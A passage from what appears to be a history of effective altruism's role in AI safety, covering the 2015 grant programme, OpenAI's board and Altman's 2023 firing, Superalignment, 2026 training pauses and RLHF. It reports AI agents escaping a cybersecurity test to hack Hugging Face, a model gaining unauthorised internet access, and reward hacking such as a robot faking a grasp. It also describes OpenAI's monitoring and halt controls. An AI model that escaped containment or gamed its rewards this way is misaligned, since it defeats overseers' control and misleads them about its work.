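Others accepted the long timescale and argued that it didn't matter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre that had helped to organise the conference, agreed in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that human-level AI was probably decades away and possibly centuries. "But we need that time", he wrote, because the technical problems were hard and society would have to adapt too. Most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Pressenza, a news agency. They may not have been typical, since researchers who thought it was centuries away had less reason to attend.

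Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made a different objection in a December 2014 essay. He argued that alarmists confused intelligence with autonomy, and that a program can be very good at solving problems and still do only what its user asks. Karnofsky had drawn a similar distinction between tools and agents, and Bostrom had already replied to it in his book. Bostrom argued that a program searching an enormous range of plans for one that meets a target may return a plan with disastrous effects that its user never thought to exclude, even if a human has to approve the plan before it is carried out.

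Newspapers tended to illustrate stories about AI risk with pictures of the Terminator. As the film *Terminator Genisys* opened, Tegmark said in the institute's press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

### Where the money went

Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference. He cited the researchers' support: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Their support was probably only part of his reason, as he had already warned about AI himself and was an adviser to Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, but the letter gave him something to fund.

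He limited the first round to $6 million over three years. The $2 million a year was about as much as MIRI and Bostrom's institute were spending combined. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting a total of $105 million.

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely before it contributed. Lempel reviewed the applications with Dario Amodei, the organisation's scientific adviser. They concluded that several good proposals would go unfunded, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. It explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that this was the first formal competition for research money in the field, and that it did not want to discourage good academics who had taken the trouble to apply.

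The institute announced 37 grants in July. It put their total at $7.1 million in its annual report and at $6.5 million in a later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual sums it published add up to about $6.7 million. Half the grants were for $125,000 or less. The largest was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy and strategy. Russell received the second largest, $342,727, to study how a machine could learn what people value. Most recipients were academics at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and other universities, and some of them studied jobs, autonomous weapons or legal liability.

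Bostrom's centre, MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism together received about $1.9 million, more than a quarter of the total. Many of the people involved knew one another. Nick Beckstead, who helped decide on Open Philanthropy's contribution, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had run MIRI, which had also submitted two. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the time.

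Small budgets may have kept some good researchers away. The institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Deep learning, which produced nearly all the systems that alignment researchers now study, was under-represented among the winners.

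### What the recipients did next

By the end of 2016 the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). One was Orseau and Armstrong's paper on off switches, which the institute counted under Bostrom's grant. In another, Evans and two colleagues addressed a flaw in most programs that learned people's values by watching them, which was the assumption that people always choose what is best for them. Such a program might conclude that a procrastinator doesn't care about finishing the job. Evans's team built a model that allowed for people's ignorance and inconsistency.

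Other papers on the institute's list had a looser connection to alignment, such as those on hash functions and on the logic of proofs for physical systems controlled by computers. Open Philanthropy's staff noticed this pattern and wrote in their *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* that they had become more concerned that researchers might describe a proposal as safety work and then do what they would have done anyway.

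Several recipients did stay with alignment or closely related work:

| Recipient | Grant | What it paid for | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | $342,727 | Teaching machines human values | Founded an alignment centre at Berkeley |
| Owain Evans | $227,212 | Inferring values from imperfect choices | Leads Truthful AI, a research group |
| Long Ouyang | $99,750 | Programs that grasp what a user means | Trained language models at OpenAI |
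| Jacob Steinhardt | $88,050 | A summer programme on rationality | Became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded the AI evaluator Transluce |
| Paul Christiano | $50,000 | Human oversight of AI decisions | Worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Katja Grace | $49,310 | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | Surveyed thousands of AI researchers |
| Ramana Kumar | $36,750 | Software for machines that reason about themselves | Joined DeepMind's alignment team |

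These seven together received about $900,000, less than a seventh of the money. Some of the grants were small. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that hers, together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Ouyang is perhaps the most striking case. He proposed to fix programs that take their users too literally and might, for example, answer "a" when asked for a word that starts with that letter. In 2022 he was first author of the paper in which OpenAI showed how to train language models to follow instructions, an important step towards ChatGPT.

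Russell, Christiano, Evans, Steinhardt and Grace were already interested in the problem before they received grants. The competition helped them continue, but it seems to have persuaded few established computer scientists to switch to the problem.

### Sharing out the credit

Bostrom was working on AI risk before effective altruism existed, so the movement did not introduce him to the subject. Altman's blog post is the best evidence that *Superintelligence* itself influenced a decision-maker.

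The Future of Life Institute had closer ties to the effective altruism movement. One of its main donors was Matt Wage, a former student of Peter Singer's who had gone into finance to give away much of his salary. Tallinn and Tegmark both spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. But Tallinn's concern about AI came from the Singularity Institute, and Tegmark was a well-connected physicist. The Future of Life Institute mattered most because it brought Musk, Russell and DeepMind's founders, who were already concerned, into one room with colleagues who were less sure.

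The effective altruism movement itself contributed reviewers, advice and a little over a sixth of the first round's money. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and the institute might have paid for some of those by trimming other grants. Amodei's advice may have mattered as much as Open Philanthropy's money. He argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round, and four of them eventually won grants. Another eight grants went to effective altruists or their organisations, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy's money, and its staff judged that their effect on the field's growth was "probably relatively small".

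AI scientists might eventually have done something like this by themselves. Horvitz and Selman had led a panel on the long-term future of AI for their professional society in 2008 and 2009. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but they wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Six years passed without a grant competition on the subject. Progress was faster after Puerto Rico, even in government. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

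Musk would probably still have worried about AI without Bostrom, and Russell would still have spoken out. But it is hard to see who other than Tallinn and Tegmark would have brought them together with the leaders of the field in January 2015, or given Musk a research programme to fund. A similar meeting might have taken place in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players and made rapid progress in AI much harder to ignore.

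## OpenAI: the 2017 grant, the board seats and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever. Effective altruists had a seat on OpenAI's board from 2017, though they never had formal power at DeepMind. In November 2023 two directors with ties to the movement helped fire Altman. He returned within five days, and both directors lost their seats.

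### What the founders were afraid of

Altman explained his worries in two blog posts in early 2015. The first, which appears in full in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, makes nearly the same argument as Bostrom in plainer words. Altman added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, came out in early March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In it, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no connection to the outside world, and a human might have to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would reliably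 avoid harming humanity.

At the end, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and joined Karnofsky's staff later that year, and Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time and whom Altman singled out ("especially Dario"). So Altman was in direct contact with the movement's main AI funder nine months before OpenAI existed.

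It isn't clear from the thanks what any of them changed. Altman had planned to write only about regulation, but after showing drafts to a few readers, he added the post on why people should be afraid. The readers who needed that explanation were probably his colleagues in the start-up world, since Karnofsky, Amodei and Muehlhauser already knew the argument. Altman had also been watching AI programs caption photographs and learn video games, and was surprised that these results impressed so few people.

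Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, and the case made many of the founders' messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

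A month later Altman wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and suggested five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy. The group never formed. Gates and Omidyar had no particular link to effective altruism, so Altman may simply have wanted technology billionaires who gave money away.

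Musk was preoccupied with Google, which owned DeepMind. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him in 2017 that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they too worried Demis Hassabis might create one. Altman gave a similar reason under oath in May 2026, saying the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

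The founders would almost certainly have started OpenAI without effective altruism. None of them mentioned it in the 2015 emails that became public, and they did not need the movement's money because Musk had promised to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors did not provide.

Rationalists and effective altruists argued with the founders about openness. OpenAI launched promising to spread AI as widely as possible. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in both groups, objected that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Someone sent his essay to Musk in January 2016. Sutskever replied to the other founders that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to AGI, and that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. His quick reply suggests he had already thought about the problem.

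### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered much broader support. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the terms. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, and Open Philanthropy would get no shares. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research wherever he saw promising work to do.

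Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to matter more than anything the grant would pay for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a company building the technology would have far more influence on the outcome than a group that only studied the risks. It also thought that researchers who wanted to work on alignment would need jobs close to the most advanced systems, and that a leading laboratory's interest would make the subject more respectable. In its view, only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly leading laboratories. It was willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

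Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the advice of its technical advisers. It did not say which ones, but it may well have relied on OpenAI's own employees to judge OpenAI's importance.

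The disclosure also shows that two of the best-known alignment researchers linked to effective altruism were working at OpenAI before the grant, so the grant did not bring them there. Karnofsky may still have made their work easier.

According to OpenAI, Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and its other donors gave a total of more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). If those figures include the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the donations. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that a much larger computing cluster would cost about $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year, so the grant's $10 million a year was useful. It became more useful that September, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, however, a donor of Open Philanthropy's size had little financial leverage.

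Within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money wasn't very important to OpenAI, the company must be getting something else from the deal, namely an endorsement from people who worried about AI. The endorsement may have helped OpenAI recruit such people. Other critics objected that the grant sped up a race to build AGI, and effective altruists later faced the same criticism over Anthropic.

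The effect of the board seat is hard to judge, because most of what a director does leaves no public trace and the emails offer only one good glimpse of Karnofsky. In the summer of 2017, the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company because they wanted far more computing power than donors seemed likely to fund. Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the talks, told him that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a charity. Altman had mentioned $100 million, but Zilis was relaying what he had told her, and Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything.

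The founders dropped the plan that month, mainly because they could not agree with Musk on who would control the company. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was still a director, they created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 may reflect Karnofsky's influence. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Effective altruists often use the term "value-aligned", and Open Philanthropy had used it to describe OpenAI's leaders a year earlier. The charter is weak evidence of Karnofsky's influence, though, because the founders already held similar views. At the end of January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins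 if everyone dies". He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review for the end of the grant, to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference, but it does not seem to have published one. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, around the time Daniela and Dario Amodei, by then his wife and brother-in-law, left OpenAI and started Anthropic.

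### Five days in November 2023

Two other directors had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, who joined in 2021, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then helped run a research centre at Georgetown University that it funded. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. By late 2023 they held two of the six seats, because three other directors had left that year. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, held the other four.

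On Friday 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever fired Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman.

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened with the departures in 2023. One or more of the outside directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He sent it to the outside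 directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. One lesson he drew was "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors had not prepared for the reaction. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, fell through. Executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman. Sutskever then signed the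 letter too. He testified in 2026 that he was trying to save the company, Ortutay and O'Brien report.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Altman agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In a podcast that Musk's lawyers brought up at the trial, Altman has since conceded that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure" (California Insider).

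### Was it about AI safety?

The explanation quickly spread that effective altruists who feared AI had tried to stop a company that was moving too fast. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first investors, publicly blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at something similar when she asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association with Open Philanthropy.

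The directors who fired Altman have given a different explanation. Toner testified that the firing had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had already said in a podcast that after years of innocent-sounding explanations from Altman, the four directors could no longer believe him, according to Fortune (2024). Altman denies being dishonest. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

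Several of the complaints about honesty did concern safety, however. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman was not open enough with the directors for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, and says he had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT. According to Futurism, Murati told lawyers that Altman had once wrongly assured her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. OpenAI had given a non-profit board control of the company so that people without a financial stake could step in if AGI became dangerous. Directors could not do that job if they couldn't trust the chief executive, even if they had no objection to any particular product.

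A paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023 linked the two issues more closely. It compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever also disliked the paper. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. So the four directors did not agree on everything, and Sutskever, who started the process, was not acting on behalf of Toner or her friends.

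The most awkward evidence for Toner is Sutskever's testimony that, when executives warned after the firing that OpenAI would be destroyed, she replied that this would be consistent with its mission. He disagreed completely at the time. Most company directors would never say what Toner reportedly said, but it makes more sense at OpenAI, whose charter promised to put humanity's interests first.

He also said that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner called this false. She wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and disputed that directors other than Sutskever favoured a merger (Marketing AI Institute quotes her reply). The talks ended almost at once. Any interest the directors had in a merger would have been consistent with OpenAI's 2019 announcement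 of the capped-profit company, which gave a reason for one by saying OpenAI was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race.

Doubts about Altman's honesty were probably the main reason for the firing, and concern about safety made dishonesty seem intolerable. The effective altruists' votes were necessary, since three votes would have been only half of the board, but so were the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the vote. Directors with no connection to the movement might also have fired a chief executive after reading that memo, though they might have taken more time and consulted Microsoft and the staff first.

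### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI made its largest public commitment to alignment up to then. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike had worked at Bostrom's institute and then at DeepMind. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

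The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of computers. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 will be less than a thousandth of what it has four years later. Even so, no company had publicly promised alignment researchers anything comparable.

The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, tested whether a weak model can be used to train a stronger one. People may one day have to supervise machines they can't fully understand, and the weak model stood in for the human supervisors. The team had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label the answers to a set of questions, then trained the much more capable GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5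 on language tasks. This method worked less well on other problems, including predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, ending the project after ten months. Leike wrote that his team had been short of computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff told reporters that the team never received its 20%. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He founded Safe Superintelligence, and Leike went to Anthropic.

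The failed firing probably doesn't fully explain why the Superalignment team ended. Sutskever's break with Altman surely harmed the team, and the directors most likely to defend it had gone. But companies often promise more computing power than they can spare, and ChatGPT had made OpenAI's computers extremely valuable for other uses. Toner and McCauley were still on the board for the team's first four months, and there is no sign that they got it the computing power OpenAI had promised.

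### What remained in 2026

By 2026 effective altruists had no formal power at OpenAI, yet the company twice stopped training its most advanced models. This is evidence that its safety work did not depend on their board seats.

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents got out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research projects where they could execute code or reach the internet, and decided case by case which projects could safely resume. It described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI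 Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety.

OpenAI's second reason for the slowdown was that a coming model, Astra, seemed able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without human guidance. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The framework's rules, first issued in December 2023, tie safeguards to what a model can do.

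OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. Unlike the share promised to Superalignment, this amount grows with the company's models.

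A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Nuclear plants and aircraft makers already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI companies can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

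According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. In the 2015 post that Karnofsky and Amodei read in draft, Altman had suggested cutting advanced AI off from outside networks.

The company also rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation. That is close to the ordinary definition of alignment, and it is also what any customer would want from an AI assistant.

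The security incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. Both pauses came soon after a model gained access it shouldn't have had, and OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the first. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

The timing of the lawsuits makes them a weaker explanation for the pauses. Musk's trial brought weeks of bad publicity about OpenAI's safety record, but in May 2026 a jury sided with the company and the judge dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. California did not sue over the Hugging Face break-in until 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, and both pauses had ended by then. OpenAI's managers may still have acted partly to avoid such a suit.

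The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the corporate restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, which left its charitable foundation with 26% of the business, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The following May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that matched its safety practices to a California law on frontier AI and to the European Union's code of practice. It said some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required.

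OpenAI had commercial reasons both to pause training and to continue it. Businesses will not buy agents that might hack another company, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the pauses caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" while Google and Anthropic were releasing rival models. A company that cared only about short-term profit would have fixed its security and kept training.

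Effective altruism's part in the 2026 measures is indirect. OpenAI's August post lists reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, among the dangers of more capable models. Karnofsky had warned about this in 2016, using the example of the altered reward sensor. Setting capability thresholds in advance also has roots close to the movement. The evaluations team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center proposed that AI companies do this in September 2023, three months before OpenAI issued its framework. But Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team at the time, was an MIT professor from mainstream machine learning.

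OpenAI would have tightened its security after the break-in regardless of who was on its board in 2017. But without the alignment researchers whom effective altruists had helped train and fund, it might have treated the break-in only as a security failure and paid less attention to why its models had behaved that way.

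## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety project that became a standard product method

OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains an AI model towards outputs that people prefer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Some effective altruists list RLHF among the movement's achievements, while other people worried about AI think it did harm by making AI more profitable.

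### How RLHF works

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good condolence letter, but most people can pick the better of two. RLHF turns choices like these into a score that a computer can maximise.

Engineers start with a language model trained to predict the next word of web pages. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. So people first write good answers to sample prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate those answers.

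Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Engineers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, much as with chess ratings, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

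Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so training changes the scores more when the person picks the option to which the model gave a lower probability.

In the last stage, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, which makes the method affordable. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and enough training on its scores will produce bad answers that score well. Engineers therefore subtract more from the score the further the model drifts from the earlier version that was trained to imitate people.

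### From a cleaning robot to a backflip

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems that researchers could start working on immediately, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (a side effect), or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

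The fifth problem, scalable oversight, led to RLHF. The robot's owner wants an office that would still please them after hours of close inspection, but they can't inspect it that closely every time the robot practises. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model on a small number of careful inspections to predict the results of others, and proposed trying this on Atari games.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addressed mainstream researchers. It argued that people could usefully discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and it described MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning.

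Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, had been writing about training AI on human judgements since 2015. He recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical, as did many alignment researchers. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

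In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Most of these people were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task. They took three to five seconds per choice.

Just 700 choices per task were enough to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks nearly as well as the tasks' real scoring rules did. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 choices per game. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one that a similar algorithm had trained using the game's real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level.

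The backflip mattered more because it had no ready-made scoring rule. The researchers themselves made about 900 choices in under an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its staff also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but that rule produced a less elegant flip.

The experiments also showed that human feedback could be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

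Some agents learned the wrong thing. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. In the table-tennis game Pong, agents that got all their feedback at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

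Both companies presented the project as safety research. OpenAI ended its announcement by advertising jobs on its safety team, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduced the project by describing DeepMind's technical safety team.

### What academics had already done

Computer scientists had been training machines on human judgements for years. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a way to train agents on rewards from a human teacher. In 2011 and 2012 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag trained agents on people's comparisons of the agents' behaviour, and Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli worked on comparisons of short clips. The formula for turning comparisons into scores comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

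Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that they collected feedback much as Wilson had proposed. But the earlier systems handled only simple tasks and often relied on features programmers had chosen by hand. Wilson's group had also tested its method only on simulated feedback. In 2017, Christiano's team made the approach work on much harder tasks, using deep neural networks and feedback from real people.

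These academics came from ordinary computer science, and Knox and Stone published before effective altruism had a name, so the idea of learning from human preferences did not originate with the movement. At most, the movement helped turn the idea into something a large AI company could use.

### Language models and ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language models from the start. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model, but it didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving then led a larger team that finished a first version in 2019. A year later, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used the method to improve summaries. OpenAI hired a few contractors for that work instead of using online crowd workers, to get more reliable judgements. Christiano eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan,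 2021). He left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling to software developers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank four to nine outputs at a time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

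The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

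InstructGPT did less well on other measures. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic text when asked to be toxic, and it was no less biased. It also sometimes accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons.

The training also took little computing power. The final run for the largest model used less than 2% of what had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better value than building bigger models. Even executives with no interest in existential risk would have found that persuasive.

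ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it by the same methods, with slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked the model's replies. OpenAI credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. It also admitted that ChatGPT was often long-winded, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

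### Training methods in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2024, developers of open models often used direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. They then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if it answers 77.

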